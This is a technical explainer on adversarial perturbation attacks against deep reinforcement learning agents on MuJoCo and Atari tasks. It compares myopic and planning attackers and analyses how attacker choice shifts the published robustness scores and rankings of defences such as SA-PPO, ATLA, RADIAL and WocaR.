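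PPO causes a related difficulty because its critic (the network that estimates values during training) learns V(s), not Q(s, a). An attacker that minimises V(ŝ) finds readings that describe a bad situation, but these may not make the victim act badly. If the walker's sensors falsely indicate that it is about to fall, it may take a careful step. Zhang and colleagues used this version in their PPO tests, and it lowered the score of an undefended Walker2d agent only from 4,620 to 4,589.

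Their Robust Sarsa attack doesn't need the victim's own critic. It learns a new Q function from episodes of the frozen victim, using an algorithm whose name lists its data: state, action, reward, state, action. The training loss is

$$L=\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum trains Q(s, a) to match the reward plus the discounted Q value of the victim's next action. The second penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that penalty, the attacker could follow a gradient that reflects a quirk of the new network rather than a real loss of return. After training, the attacker minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) at each step, as in MinQ.

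MinQ and Robust Sarsa both count the reward for the rest of the episode, but $Q^\pi$ is the return if the victim gets accurate readings from the next step onwards. Let $D(s)=V^\pi(s)-\underline V(s)$ be the largest loss that an attacker can cause starting from s. Subtracting the two Q functions gives

$$\underline Q(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,D(s')$$

MinQ leaves out the last term, which measures how vulnerable the victim will be after action a. If a fast stride and a slow one have the same Q value, MinQ ranks them equally, even if the walker is far easier to topple after the fast one.

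### A two-step example

Suppose a victim makes two decisions, only the second decision earns a reward, and rewards aren't discounted. The victim doesn't randomise, and the attacker can make it take either of two actions at each decision.

| First action | Second decision with accurate readings | Second decision under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | +10 | −20 |
| a2 | +9 | +6 |

With accurate readings, the victim takes a1 and collects 10. To find the optimal attack, start at the end:

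1. After a1, the attacker can choose between +10 and −20, so the worst-case value is −20.
2. After a2, it can choose between +9 and +6, so the worst-case value is +6.
3. At the first decision it compares −20 with +6 and wants the victim to take a1. The victim already prefers a1, so the attacker leaves the first reading accurate. It attacks only the second decision, and the victim ends with −20.

The myopic attackers all intervene at the first decision, which moves the victim away from the state where it was most vulnerable. MinBest makes a1 less likely, so the victim switches to a2. MAD maximizes the change in behaviour, and a2 is the only alternative. MinQ also picks a2, because its $Q^\pi$ value is 9 and a1's is 10. At the second decision each attacker forces the worse outcome, and the victim ends with +6.

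If −20 becomes −M, where M is any positive number, the optimal attacker forces −M. The myopic attackers still stop at +6, because none of their scores at the first decision depends on M. The gap is M + 6, which has no upper limit. The myopic attackers take only 4 of the M + 10 points that an attacker could take from the victim. No fixed factor can therefore convert a score under a myopic attack into the worst-case return.

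If the rewards have a fixed range, that range limits the gap, but the gap can still cover almost all of it. Randomness in the victim also narrows the gap. Suppose that after a1 the victim makes the costly mistake by itself 1 per cent of the time. The Q value of a1 is then 9.9 − 0.01M, which falls below 9 once M exceeds 90, and MinQ then picks a1 as well. If the victim never makes the mistake by itself, the Q value of a1 doesn't depend on M, so MinQ doesn't pick a1 however large M is.

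### What Sun and colleagues prove about greedy attacks

Sun and colleagues state in Lemma 25 that for some environment and some victim, no MinBest attacker is optimal. Their proof uses a victim that randomises. In the first state, it takes a1 with probability β₁ and moves to a second state; otherwise it takes a2, collects r₃ and stops. In the second state, it takes a1 with probability β₂ and collects r₁; otherwise it takes a2 and collects r₂. The attacker can shift these two probabilities by up to ε₁ and ε₂.

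The rewards have to satisfy three conditions:

- $r_1>r_2$, so a1 is the better action in the second state.
- $\beta_2r_1+(1-\beta_2)r_2>r_3$, so moving on to the second state is better than stopping if there is no attack.
- $(\beta_2-\epsilon_2)r_1+(1-\beta_2+\epsilon_2)r_2<r_3$, so moving on is worse than stopping if the attacker strikes in the second state.

Let U be the left-hand side of the third condition, which is the value of the second state under attack. MinBest makes a1 less likely in both states and leaves the victim with $(\beta_1-\epsilon_1)U+(1-\beta_1+\epsilon_1)r_3$. A better attacker makes a1 *more* likely in the first state and less likely only in the second. This changes the return by

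$$2\epsilon_1(U-r_3)<0$$

For example, take β₁ = 0.7, β₂ = 0.9, both shifts equal to 0.3, and rewards r₁ = 10, r₂ = −20 and r₃ = 5. The victim's expected reward is 6.4 without an attack, 2.2 under MinBest and −2 under the better attack.

In the printed proof, the labels beside the first two conditions are swapped, and one form of the third condition has r₂ where r₁ should be. That form requires only r₃ > r₂, which is too weak. The proof works with the corrected conditions given above.

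Lemma 26, about MaxWorst, is weaker. For some environment and victim, *at least one* MaxWorst attacker is not optimal, but another attacker with an equally good MaxWorst score might be. The lemmas on MinQ and MaxDiff are weaker in the same way.

Sun and colleagues consider two versions of MaxWorst. If $Q^\pi$ determines the worst action, their counterexample has the same structure as the two-step example. Their proof then establishes more than the lemma states, because MaxWorst produces only one perturbed policy in the counterexample, and that policy isn't optimal.

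In the other version, the worst action is the one with the lowest value under the worst possible policy. The counterexample for this version depends on a tie. The victim makes one decision among three actions, and MaxWorst moves as much probability as it can to the worst of them. Its score is the same whether that probability comes from the best action or the middle one, although taking it from the best does more damage.

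This version accounts for later mistakes, and it would solve the two-step example by comparing −20 with +6. It errs in the opposite direction by assuming that the victim will make the worst move at every later step, whether or not the attacker can force it. If the budget were too small to force the −20, this attacker would still let the victim take a1 and collect 10, when it could have held the victim to 6. Sun and colleagues also note that an attacker usually has access only to the victim's current policy, not a worst one.

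All four lemmas are existence results. They rule out a general guarantee for greedy attacks, but they don't establish how often such attacks fall short in Walker2d or Pong.

### Choosing when to strike

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, limit the number of steps at which the attacker may strike. Their strategically timed attack strikes only when the victim has a strong preference:

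$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)>\beta$$

The reasoning is that a wrong move matters most when the victim clearly prefers one move to another. In five Atari games, attacking at a quarter of the time steps was enough to significantly reduce the rewards of agents trained with DQN and with A3C, an algorithm that trains a randomised policy. According to Pattanaik and colleagues, Kos and Song (2017) instead add noise only when the victim's value function exceeds a threshold.

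Timing can make up for a lack of planning. If the Q values 10 and 9 in the two-step example are converted into probabilities as Huang and colleagues do for DQN, the preference c is 0.46 at the first decision and almost 1 at the second, after a1. With β at 0.9, the timed attacker strikes only at the second decision and forces −20, with half as many strikes as MinBest.

But this is luck. If the first choice is between 10 and 5, c is already 0.99 there, so the attacker strikes immediately. The victim takes a2 and can no longer reach the −20. The rule only measures how strongly the victim prefers its current move, which may be unrelated to how vulnerable it will be later.

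In the standard test, the attacker may attack at every step, so limiting the number of attacks can't lower the worst-case return. A limit can lower the score only if the attacker would otherwise have attacked at the wrong moments.

The enchanting attack, from the same paper by Lin and colleagues, does plan a sequence. It has a target state $s_g$, and it looks for a series of actions that brings the victim as close to it as possible after H steps:

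$$\min\ \|s_{t+H}-s_g\|$$

A video prediction model estimates where each series of actions would lead, and the attacker then crafts perturbations that make the victim take the series leading towards a target state. In three of the five games, the attack brought the victim to the target within 40 steps more than 70 per cent of the time. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, points out that the attack aims to reach a chosen state and not just to reduce the return. How far the return falls depends on who chooses the target and how well they choose it.

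Pattanaik and colleagues argue that this planning is unnecessary because a trained agent's value function already contains information about the worst sequence of actions, so an attacker can use that function directly. The two-step example contradicts this for $Q^\pi$, since the Q values at the first decision are 10 and 9 and neither reflects the −20. A value function contains information about the worst sequence only if its training included the worst later actions.

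### Looking N steps ahead

The critical point attack of Jianwen Sun and colleagues (2020) looks a limited number of steps ahead. According to Belaire and colleagues' paper on ACoE, before the attacker delivers its perturbations, it computes how much the score would fall N steps ahead. Their tests include a stronger version that samples more and longer trajectories.

An idealised form of this attack shows what each further step of planning adds. Let $W_0(s)=V^\pi(s)$ be the value if nobody attacks, and define

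$$W_N(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{N-1}(s')\Big]$$

$W_N$ is the lowest return that an attacker can force with perturbations at the next N steps only. At N = 1 the attacker is MinQ. In the two-step example N = 2 is already optimal. As N grows, $W_N$ approaches the worst-case value, and

$$\max_s\big[W_N(s)-\underline V(s)\big]\le\gamma^N\max_sD(s)$$

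At γ = 0.99, the remaining error can be up to 90 per cent of the largest possible loss for N = 10 and 37 per cent for N = 100. These are worst-case limits. If an attacker can make a walker fall from any position in ten steps, planning ten steps ahead will find most of the damage.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2020) make the same comparison for attacks on the victim's actions in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their myopic attacker has a separate budget at every step and minimises the reward at that step. Their look-ahead attacker has one budget for several consecutive steps and uses an approximate model of the environment to divide it among them, so it can save most of the budget for when the victim is vulnerable. With the same total budget, the look-ahead attacker did considerably more damage. Both attackers change the torque itself,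 so their scores aren't comparable with those from the standard test.

### Where Robust Sarsa belongs

Papers draw the line between myopic and long-horizon attackers in different places, and they classify Robust Sarsa as both. Sun and colleagues list it under MinQ as a heuristic, while Andam and colleagues group it with SA-RL and PA-AD as a learned attacker used mainly to test "long-term robustness".

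Both groupings have a basis. Robust Sarsa does count reward up to the end of the episode, but it learns from episodes in which nobody attacks the victim. It helps to compare the value that Robust Sarsa trains its network to predict with the one that the WocaR defence uses for its worst-case network, as Andam and colleagues write it out:

$$\text{Robust Sarsa: } r+\gamma Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{WocaR: } r+\gamma\min_{\hat a}Q(s',\hat a)$$

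In Robust Sarsa, a′ is the action the victim took next, after an accurate reading. In WocaR, $\hat a$ ranges over all the actions some allowed reading could make the victim take. If the victim doesn't randomise, solving the first equation exactly gives $Q^\pi$, and solving the second exactly gives $\underline Q$. Replacing a′ with the minimum would therefore turn Robust Sarsa into a long-horizon attack. The extra penalty in Robust Sarsa's loss only smooths Q around the current action, so it doesn't have this effect.

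Repeatedly recomputing the Q function and attacking again would also remove the myopia. Suppose an attacker computes $Q^\pi$ exactly, attacks with MinQ, computes the victim's Q function *under that attack*, minimises the new function, and so on. This is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP. Each round lowers the victim's value in each state or leaves it unchanged, and in a finite environment the process ends at an optimal attacker. In the two-step example, the second round is enough because the Q value of a1 has fallen to −20. Robust Sarsa stops after the first round. To continue, it would also need to explore, because the first-round attack always sends the victim to a2 and so generates no data on what happens after a1.

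The table sorts the attacks by what their scores count.

| Attack | Future reward | The attacker's own later perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MinBest, MAD | none | none |
| Strategically timed | none | none |
| MaxWorst with $Q^\pi$, MinQ, Robust Sarsa | whole episode | none |
| Enchanting | none, only the distance to a target state | up to the planning horizon |
| Critical point | N steps | up to N steps |
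| SA-RL, PA-AD | whole episode | whole episode |

Robust Sarsa counts as myopic here because the classification depends only on the right-hand column. An attacker in Andam and colleagues' category of learned attackers can therefore need training, and be sensitive to its settings, without planning any of its later perturbations. If Robust Sarsa is the only learned attacker in an attack suite, the suite may contain no attacker that plans. Robust Sarsa can still be a strong attack. In Andam and colleagues' tests, it produced the lowest return for 10 of the 18 combinations of defence and task, ahead of both SA-RL and PA-AD.

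Other classifications have similar problems. Belaire and colleagues describe myopic perturbations as "independent of future states and actions". Read literally, this definition excludes MinQ, since a Q value is an average over future states and actions. They count the strategically timed attack as long-horizon, although the preference c depends only on the current state. In their tests, they make that attacker stronger by giving it a larger perturbation budget, not by letting it plan further ahead.

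*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into gradient-based ones, which consider only the current step, and reward-based ones, which use future reward. Robust Sarsa is both gradient-based and reward-based, because it uses a gradient to find a perturbation that lowers future reward. PA-AD is also both, since it has a gradient-based actor and a reward-driven director. Belaire and colleagues call MAD reward-based, though its formula contains no reward.

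He and colleagues also think that existing reward-based attacks do not account for the link between the current perturbation and earlier ones. Their attacker takes past states and perturbations as input, and it does about 3 per cent better than the existing reward-based baseline. An optimal attacker does not need this history against a victim without memory, though it may help an imperfect attacker learn.

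### When a myopic attack is optimal

MinQ chooses one action over another when the first has a lower $Q^\pi$. By the formula with D(s′), the optimal attacker makes the same choice as long as the difference in $Q^\pi$ is larger than any extra vulnerability, discounted by γ, that the rejected action would have brought. In the two-step example, MinQ gains 1 point by forcing a2 instead of a1. But the attacker could later have taken 30 points from the victim after a1 and can take only 3 after a2, so MinQ gives up 27 points of later damage.

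If every possible next state is equally vulnerable, the last term is the same for all actions and MinQ is optimal. This happens, for example, when the agent's actions don't influence what happens next, as in a program that picks an advertisement for each of a series of unrelated visitors. In that example, even an attacker that minimises only the immediate reward is optimal. MinQ is also optimal if the attacker may attack only once, at a step fixed in advance, because the victim gets accurate readings afterwards, as MinQ assumes.

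MinBest and MAD need stronger conditions to be optimal, since they don't compare the consequences of different actions. With two actions, MinBest is optimal if the victim's preferred action is always the better one *under continued attack*. With more than two, it also matters which other action the victim switches to.

All these conditions assume that the attacker finds the exact minimum of its score and, for MinQ, that it has the exact Q function. Nobody can check the conditions directly in a real game or robot task, but the agent's game score sometimes shows that planning could not have made an attack more damaging. Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended DQN agents with a version of MinBest that takes ten small gradient steps, at a budget of 1/255. The agents scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible scores in those games. A Pong agent with the DQN version of their smoothing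 defence scored 21 under the same attack. An agent's return under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case return, but 21 is the highest possible score in Pong, so this result doesn't show whether another attack could do more damage.

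## How far the choice of attacker changes the reported score

On Ant, a four-legged robot, an agent with the SA-PPO smoothing defence earns 4,292 points without an attack. All the attacks have a budget of 0.15. Under MAD, which looks for the largest change in the agent's action at each step, it earns 4,662. Robust Sarsa lowers the score to 3,412. The two attackers that plan, SA-RL and PA-AD, lower it to 2,511 and −1,296 respectively.

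A tester who ran only MAD would have concluded that attacks do not harm this agent. The clean return is an upper bound on the worst-case return, so a MAD score above it adds no information about the worst case. With 50 episodes, the 370-point difference between the MAD score and the clean return is about four standard errors, so it isn't sampling noise.

### The tests of 2021 and 2022

Zhang and colleagues published the scores up to SA-RL in 2021, and Sun and colleagues added PA-AD later that year. Both groups averaged over 50 episodes and used the usual budgets. The attacks took different amounts of effort. MAD needs no training, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the lowest score across 30 trained value functions for Robust Sarsa and across 100 to 200 trained attackers for SA-RL.

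Zhang and colleagues chose the median of 21 agents to represent each defence on each task. They ranked the agents by their lowest score under random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and an attack that uses the victim's critic, then attacked only the median agent with SA-RL. The ranking included no planning attacker, so the chosen agent might not have been the median under SA-RL.

For the victims that appear in both papers, the scores under MAD, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL are nearly identical. Sun and colleagues evidently reused the earlier scores and added only the PA-AD column. The comparison therefore holds the victim fixed only if they ran PA-AD against the same trained networks.

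The table gives selected results. Its ATLA agents have a recurrent network and also train with the SA-PPO smoothing penalty.

| Task | Victim | Clean | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | no defence | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
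| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | no defence | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

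In 2022 Liang and colleagues extended this comparison to RADIAL and their own defence, WocaR. They kept the same budgets and 50 episodes, and trained 100 attackers each for SA-RL and PA-AD. Their table covers six kinds of agent on four tasks, for a total of 24 victims, though most of the scores for the four older kinds again match those in the earlier papers.

For all 24, the MAD score is at least 1,100 points above the lowest score from any attack. The median gap is about 2,090 points, on tasks where clean returns run from about 3,200 to 7,100. These gaps are the evidence for the fourth premise of the argument against relying on myopic attacks, that the gap is large in practice. Atari has similar cases, such as an undefended Pong agent that scores 15 under MAD and −21, the lowest possible score, under PA-AD.

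### Stopped, or made to run backwards

Most of the reward in Ant and HalfCheetah comes from forward speed. An attacker that only stops the robot removes that reward but doesn't take the score far below zero.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with frames from attacked episodes. Under Robust Sarsa, the undefended agents stop moving and collect a small positive reward, less than a tenth of what they earn without an attack. Under SA-RL, they travel in the wrong direction, so the HalfCheetah score is −660 instead of 489 and the Ant score is −872 instead of 268.

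Planning is a likely reason for the difference. Running backwards takes a long series of coordinated movements. A single backward push lowers the victim's score only slightly if its readings are accurate from the next step onwards, because it can recover and run forwards again. Robust Sarsa values each perturbation on the assumption that later readings will be accurate. SA-RL learns from episodes in which its own attacks continue, so it can learn that a small push now makes a backward gait possible later.

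Hopper and Walker2d offer less scope for this. An episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot keeps the reward it has earned, so the attacker gains mostly by making it fall early. Even PA-AD leaves the undefended agents with positive scores, 160 in Hopper and 804 in Walker2d.

Liang and colleagues also describe differences in how the victims move. In Walker2d, a PA-ATLA agent hops on one leg, which they suspect is a sign of overfitting to the attacker it trained with, while their WocaR agent lowers its body. A lower body plausibly makes it harder for an attacker to cause a fall, but the evidence comes from recorded episodes, not from a measurement of how posture affects the score.

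### A score that hardly moves

The SA-PPO agent on HalfCheetah earns 3,632 points without an attack, 3,619 with random noise and 3,624 under MAD. It keeps 83 per cent of its clean return under SA-RL and 69 per cent under PA-AD. Among the other victims in the table, only the PA-ATLA agent on Hopper keeps as large a share under PA-AD, and it loses more to SA-RL.

MAD does no more damage here than random noise, and only slightly more to the SA-PPO agent on Hopper, which earns 2,652 under MAD and 2,710 with noise. This is because MAD searches for the same change that SA-PPO penalises during training. Testing SA-PPO with MAD therefore mainly checks whether the penalty worked, and provides little information about what the remaining small changes could do if an attacker coordinated them.

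Another result suggests that the size of the change in the victim's action is a poor predictor of the damage. Zhang and colleagues ran a "snooping" attack, from a 2019 paper by Inkawhich and colleagues, which doesn't use the victim's network. The attacker records 100 episodes, trains an imitation of the victim on them, runs MAD against the imitation and passes the perturbations to the real victim. Access to the victim's own network should make it easier to find the largest change in the action, but against the SA-PPO agent on Ant, the snooping attack leaves 4,079 points, 583 fewer than MAD leaves with that access.

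The SA-PPO agent's score on HalfCheetah is steady but low, at about half the undefended agent's score when nobody attacks. The ATLA agent's score drops much further, from 6,157 without an attack to 2,576 under PA-AD, but still ends slightly above SA-PPO's. These scores give no clear reason to prefer either agent for its worst-case return, but ATLA looks much better for someone who expects attacks to be rare.

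### Planning is not the only thing that varies

Planning does not explain the whole fall from 4,662 to −1,296, because 3,807 of the 5,958 points lie between SA-RL and PA-AD, which both plan. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD uses the gradients of the victim's network, and it chooses far fewer numbers at each step. Better information and an easier search could each account for part of the difference between them.

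Two other comparisons are more informative about planning:

- **MAD and SA-RL.** MAD uses the victim's network and SA-RL doesn't, but SA-RL produces the lower score for all 24 victims in the 2022 table. Extra knowledge of the victim can't explain that. SA-RL does have two other advantages, though, because it trains on the victim's reward and its developers tried many settings.
- **Robust Sarsa and PA-AD.** Both use the victim's gradients, both take future reward into account and both need training, but only PA-AD plans for its own later perturbations. It produces the lower score for all 24 victims. On Ant, the SA-PPO agent falls from 3,412 to −1,296.

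The second comparison is the closest these tables come to isolating the effect of planning, but it is imperfect. The attacks learn in different ways, and Liang and colleagues trained 100 PA-AD attackers against each victim but only 30 value functions for Robust Sarsa. The result also depends on the search for attackers. In the 2026 re-test with 2,328 attackers per agent, Robust Sarsa often did more damage than PA-AD.

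More attempts lower the reported score partly through luck, because the tester keeps the lowest of many noisy averages. For the SA-PPO agent on Ant, the standard error of the SA-RL score is about 158 points. If 100 to 200 attackers were all equally strong, the lowest average would be about 400 points below their true mean. Luck could therefore account for nearly half of the 901-point gap between Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, but only a small part of the 2,151-point gap between MAD and SA-RL. More attempts also lower the score because some settings train a stronger attacker, and a wider search is more likely to include them.

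A cleaner experiment would train PA-AD twice against the same victim, with the same budget and number of attempts, and change only the director's discount factor. At 0 the director would minimise only the next reward, while at 0.99 it would also take later rewards into account. The difference between the two scores would measure how much planning helps that attacker, since its access to the victim would be the same in both runs. None of these tables includes such a pair of runs.

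### When the ranking changes

How much a test overstates an agent's worst-case return depends on the attack and the agent, so a myopic test can rank agents incorrectly. The errors can be large enough to put an undefended agent ahead of a defended one.

Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended HalfCheetah agent with a recurrent network. Under MAD it scored 4,768 points, compared with 3,624 for the SA-PPO agent. Under SA-RL it scored −886, while the SA-PPO agent scored 3,028. Both agents faced the same attack budget. A reader who saw only the MAD scores would have chosen the undefended agent, even though SA-RL makes it run backwards.

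Training against a weak attacker can also make an agent look more robust than it is. In Hopper, an agent trained against the critic-based attack of Pattanaik and colleagues scores 2,681 points under that attack, compared with 1,464 for an undefended agent. Under the SA-RL attack, the trained agent scores lower than the undefended one, 291 points to 636.

The 2022 table by Liang and colleagues has reversals among stronger defences:

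| Task | Victim | MAD | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | RADIAL | 4,494 | 1,395 |
| Walker2d | WocaR | 4,177 | 2,722 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,024 | 2,248 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,240 | 220 |
| Ant | RADIAL | 4,777 | 1,544 |

On Walker2d, RADIAL has the highest MAD score of the six agents but comes third under PA-AD, with about half of WocaR's score. On Ant, ATLA leads RADIAL by 463 points under MAD but trails it by 1,324 under PA-AD. ATLA was trained against an SA-RL attacker and still scores 3,765 under SA-RL. Its low score under PA-AD suggests that it learned to resist the type of attack used in training, but not every attack within the budget.

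The problem also affects agents other than ATLA. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent, which was trained against a PA-AD attacker, scores 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL. PA-AD is usually the stronger attack, but SA-RL also does more damage to the undefended agent on HalfCheetah and to WocaR on Hopper.

Even with the same set of attacks, the ranking can depend on how the tester combines the scores. Sun and colleagues report an average across five attacks, including random noise. On Walker2d, SA-PPO beats ATLA by that average, 3,259 to 3,178, but ATLA has the higher lowest score, 1,224 to 1,042. Adding a weak attack raises the average but leaves the lowest score unchanged, so the average is a poor estimate of the worst case.

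Some of these leads are too small to show which agent is better. On HalfCheetah under PA-AD, ATLA is 64 points ahead of SA-PPO, but the standard error of ATLA's score is about 219, based on the standard deviation of 1,548 that Sun and colleagues report. It is safe to conclude only that ATLA's lead of 2,166 points under MAD has disappeared.

### The same defences in the ACoE tests

In their 2025 conference paper on the ACoE defence, Belaire and colleagues divide their attacks by horizon. They label MAD and PGD myopic, and the strategically timed attack, the critical point attack and PA-AD long-horizon. PGD, short for projected gradient descent, searches for a perturbation in ten small gradient steps and keeps it within the budget.

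The scores for each defence are averages over five policies trained with different random seeds, each run for 50 test episodes. This is better than testing one selected agent because the averages also reflect variation between training runs. The table gives the results for RADIAL and WocaR.

| Task | RADIAL, MAD | WocaR, MAD | RADIAL, PA-AD | WocaR, PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 4,008 | 3,530 | 3,441 | 4,148 |
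| Hopper | 2,401 | 1,510 | 2,288 | 2,387 |
| Walker2d | 3,895 | 3,928 | 3,703 | 3,895 |
| Ant | 3,210 | 3,520 | 2,567 | 2,779 |

On HalfCheetah, RADIAL leads WocaR by 478 points under MAD and trails it by 707 under PA-AD. RADIAL may therefore resist myopic attacks better, and WocaR planning attacks. That would fit their designs, since RADIAL smooths the policy and WocaR estimates the worst-case value.

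WocaR scores higher under PA-AD (4,148) than under MAD (3,530). An optimal attacker with the same budget would have done at least as much damage as MAD, so this PA-AD run didn't find WocaR's worst case. PGD did more damage than MAD, reducing the score to 3,475 with a budget of 0.1 rather than MAD's 0.15.

The lowest scores across the three attacks are 3,441 for RADIAL and 3,475 for WocaR. The two defences are nearly equal by this measure, and which one appears better depends on which attack the tester considers. On Hopper, the lowest scores are 2,288 for RADIAL and 1,510 for WocaR, although WocaR scores slightly higher under PA-AD alone.

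Other agents show the same pattern as WocaR. Belaire and colleagues tested eight kinds of agent on the four tasks, counting two versions of ACoE separately, as well as Protected with and without its adaptation between episodes. In 5 of the 32 combinations of agent and task, the agent scores higher under PA-AD than under MAD. In 9, it scores higher under PA-AD than under at least one of the two myopic attacks.

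Belaire and colleagues ran the timed and critical point attacks at increasing strengths and reported the results as curves. They also saved the PA-AD attacker at five stages of its training to see how the score changes as the attacker improves. They conclude that the ACoE agents hold up better than the alternatives as the attackers get stronger. They left Protected out of these comparisons because it isn't a fixed victim.

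### Different budgets and different amounts of search

Differences in attack budget may explain part of the anomaly. Belaire and colleagues gave MAD a budget of 0.15 on every MuJoCo task, which is usual for HalfCheetah and Ant but twice the usual budget for Hopper and three times that for Walker2d. They don't report PA-AD's budget. If PA-AD had the usual 0.075 on Hopper, MAD could change each reading by twice as much, which might explain why WocaR scored only 1,510 under MAD. The same explanation works on HalfCheetah only if PA-AD's budget was below 0.15.

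The amount of search also differed. Belaire and colleagues trained PA-AD for 500 episodes against each victim, using the same training for every victim and task. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is at most 500,000 steps. Liang and colleagues searched for good settings and kept the lowest score from 100 trained attackers.

The scores for RADIAL on Walker2d are consistent with a less thorough search by Belaire and colleagues. The clean return is 5,251 in both papers, but PA-AD reduces it to 1,395 in the tests by Liang and colleagues and only to 3,703 in those by Belaire and colleagues. The undefended Ant agents also have similar clean returns, 5,687 in the tests by Sun and colleagues and 5,620 in those by Belaire and colleagues, but PA-AD reduces them to −2,580 and −121 respectively. A larger budget would make the attack stronger, so the attack in the tests by Belaire and colleagues either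 had a smaller budget or was less effective for some other reason.

The HalfCheetah reversal between RADIAL and WocaR does not appear in the 2022 results, where WocaR leads under both attacks, by 5,850 to 3,994 under MAD and by 4,269 to 2,674 under PA-AD. The papers differ most on WocaR's score under MAD, which is 5,850 in the 2022 results and 3,530 in the other paper at the same budget. This difference of 2,320 points is larger than the gap between the two defences in either paper. The WocaR agents also had different clean returns, 6,032 and 5,220, so they were probably not equally good before the attacks.

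RADIAL's score of 4,008 under MAD is exactly what Oikarinen and colleagues reported when they introduced the defence, so Belaire and colleagues may have reused that score instead of measuring it again. If so, the MAD and PA-AD scores may come from different RADIAL agents, in which case the change of attacker alone wouldn't explain the fall from 4,008 to 3,441.

Some of the scores in the ACoE paper also contradict each other. Protected without adaptation scores 4,551 under MAD on HalfCheetah in one table and 3,997 in another. The first table gives 3,997 as its PGD score, and 4,551 appears elsewhere as the score after ten rounds of adaptation. The scores 3,997 and 2,331 are listed in one place for MAD and PA-AD on HalfCheetah, and in another for a version of Protected without memory on Ant, under no attack and MAD. These look like copying errors. They don't directly affect the WocaR scores,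 but they are a good reason not to read much into a difference of a hundred points.

In the 2026 re-test by Andam and colleagues, WocaR's lowest score on a newer version of HalfCheetah was −88.8, for agents trained without the added smoothing loss. Its scores on HalfCheetah under the PA-AD attack, 4,269 in 2022 and 4,148 in the ACoE paper, might on their own suggest a worst-case return a little above 4,000, since they agree better than its scores under MAD.

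## Why a long-horizon attacker can be the weaker test

In the Atari game RoadRunner, an undefended DQN agent scores 46,278 points when not attacked. Sun and colleagues attacked this agent with a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step, and averaged each score over 1,000 episodes.

| Attack | Plans its later perturbations | Victim's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | no | 44,725 |
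| SA-RL | yes | 43,615 |
| MAD | no | 36,074 |
| MinBest | no | 17,012 |
| MinQ | no | 5,765 |
| PA-AD | yes | 0 |

SA-RL plans for the whole episode but does barely more damage than random noise. MinBest only makes the victim's preferred move less likely, yet it cuts the score by almost two-thirds. A tester who replaced MinBest with SA-RL because it plans ahead would have reported a score of 43,615 instead of 17,012.

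An attacker can miss the worst-case return because it minimises the wrong quantity, or because it minimises the right one badly. Let $\hat\nu$ be the attacker that a tester actually obtains, and $\nu_f$ an attacker that minimises the same objective exactly. The amount by which the test overstates the worst-case return then splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi,\hat\nu)-J^*(\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi,\nu_f)-J^*(\pi)}_{\text{objective gap}}+\underbrace{J(\pi,\hat\nu)-J(\pi,\nu_f)}_{\text{optimisation gap}}$$

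SA-RL is trained to minimise the victim's return, so it has no objective gap and all of its error comes from optimisation. MinBest can have a large objective gap, but it usually gets close to the minimum of its own objective by using the gradient of the victim's network.

The worst-case return on RoadRunner is 0, because the score can't fall any lower and PA-AD brings it to 0. The agent still scores 43,615 points under SA-RL, so that is SA-RL's optimisation gap.

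Sun and colleagues ran 13 such tests, seven on DQN agents and six on agents trained with A2C, which is closely related to A3C. MinBest did more damage than SA-RL in all 13, and the agent's score under SA-RL was always within 10 per cent of its score under random noise. Agents always scored lowest under PA-AD, which also plans.

### Why SA-RL fails on images

SA-RL starts with random perturbations and learns which of them lower the return. In an image, the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels nearly cancel out.

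Suppose the network's output is linear near the true state and depends on n inputs, each with a weight of size w. Changing every input by ε with the right sign shifts the output by nεw. With random signs, the typical shift is √n εw, which is smaller by a factor of √n. This factor is about 4 for the 17 numbers in a Walker2d observation and 168 for the 28,224 numbers in four Atari frames.

An untrained SA-RL attacker in Atari therefore achieves less than 1 per cent of the possible shift, which rarely changes the victim's top-ranked move. If no perturbation changes a move, every perturbation earns the same reward and the attacker has nothing to learn from. Real networks aren't linear, but the calculation fits the RoadRunner result, where random noise lowers the victim's score by only about 3 per cent.

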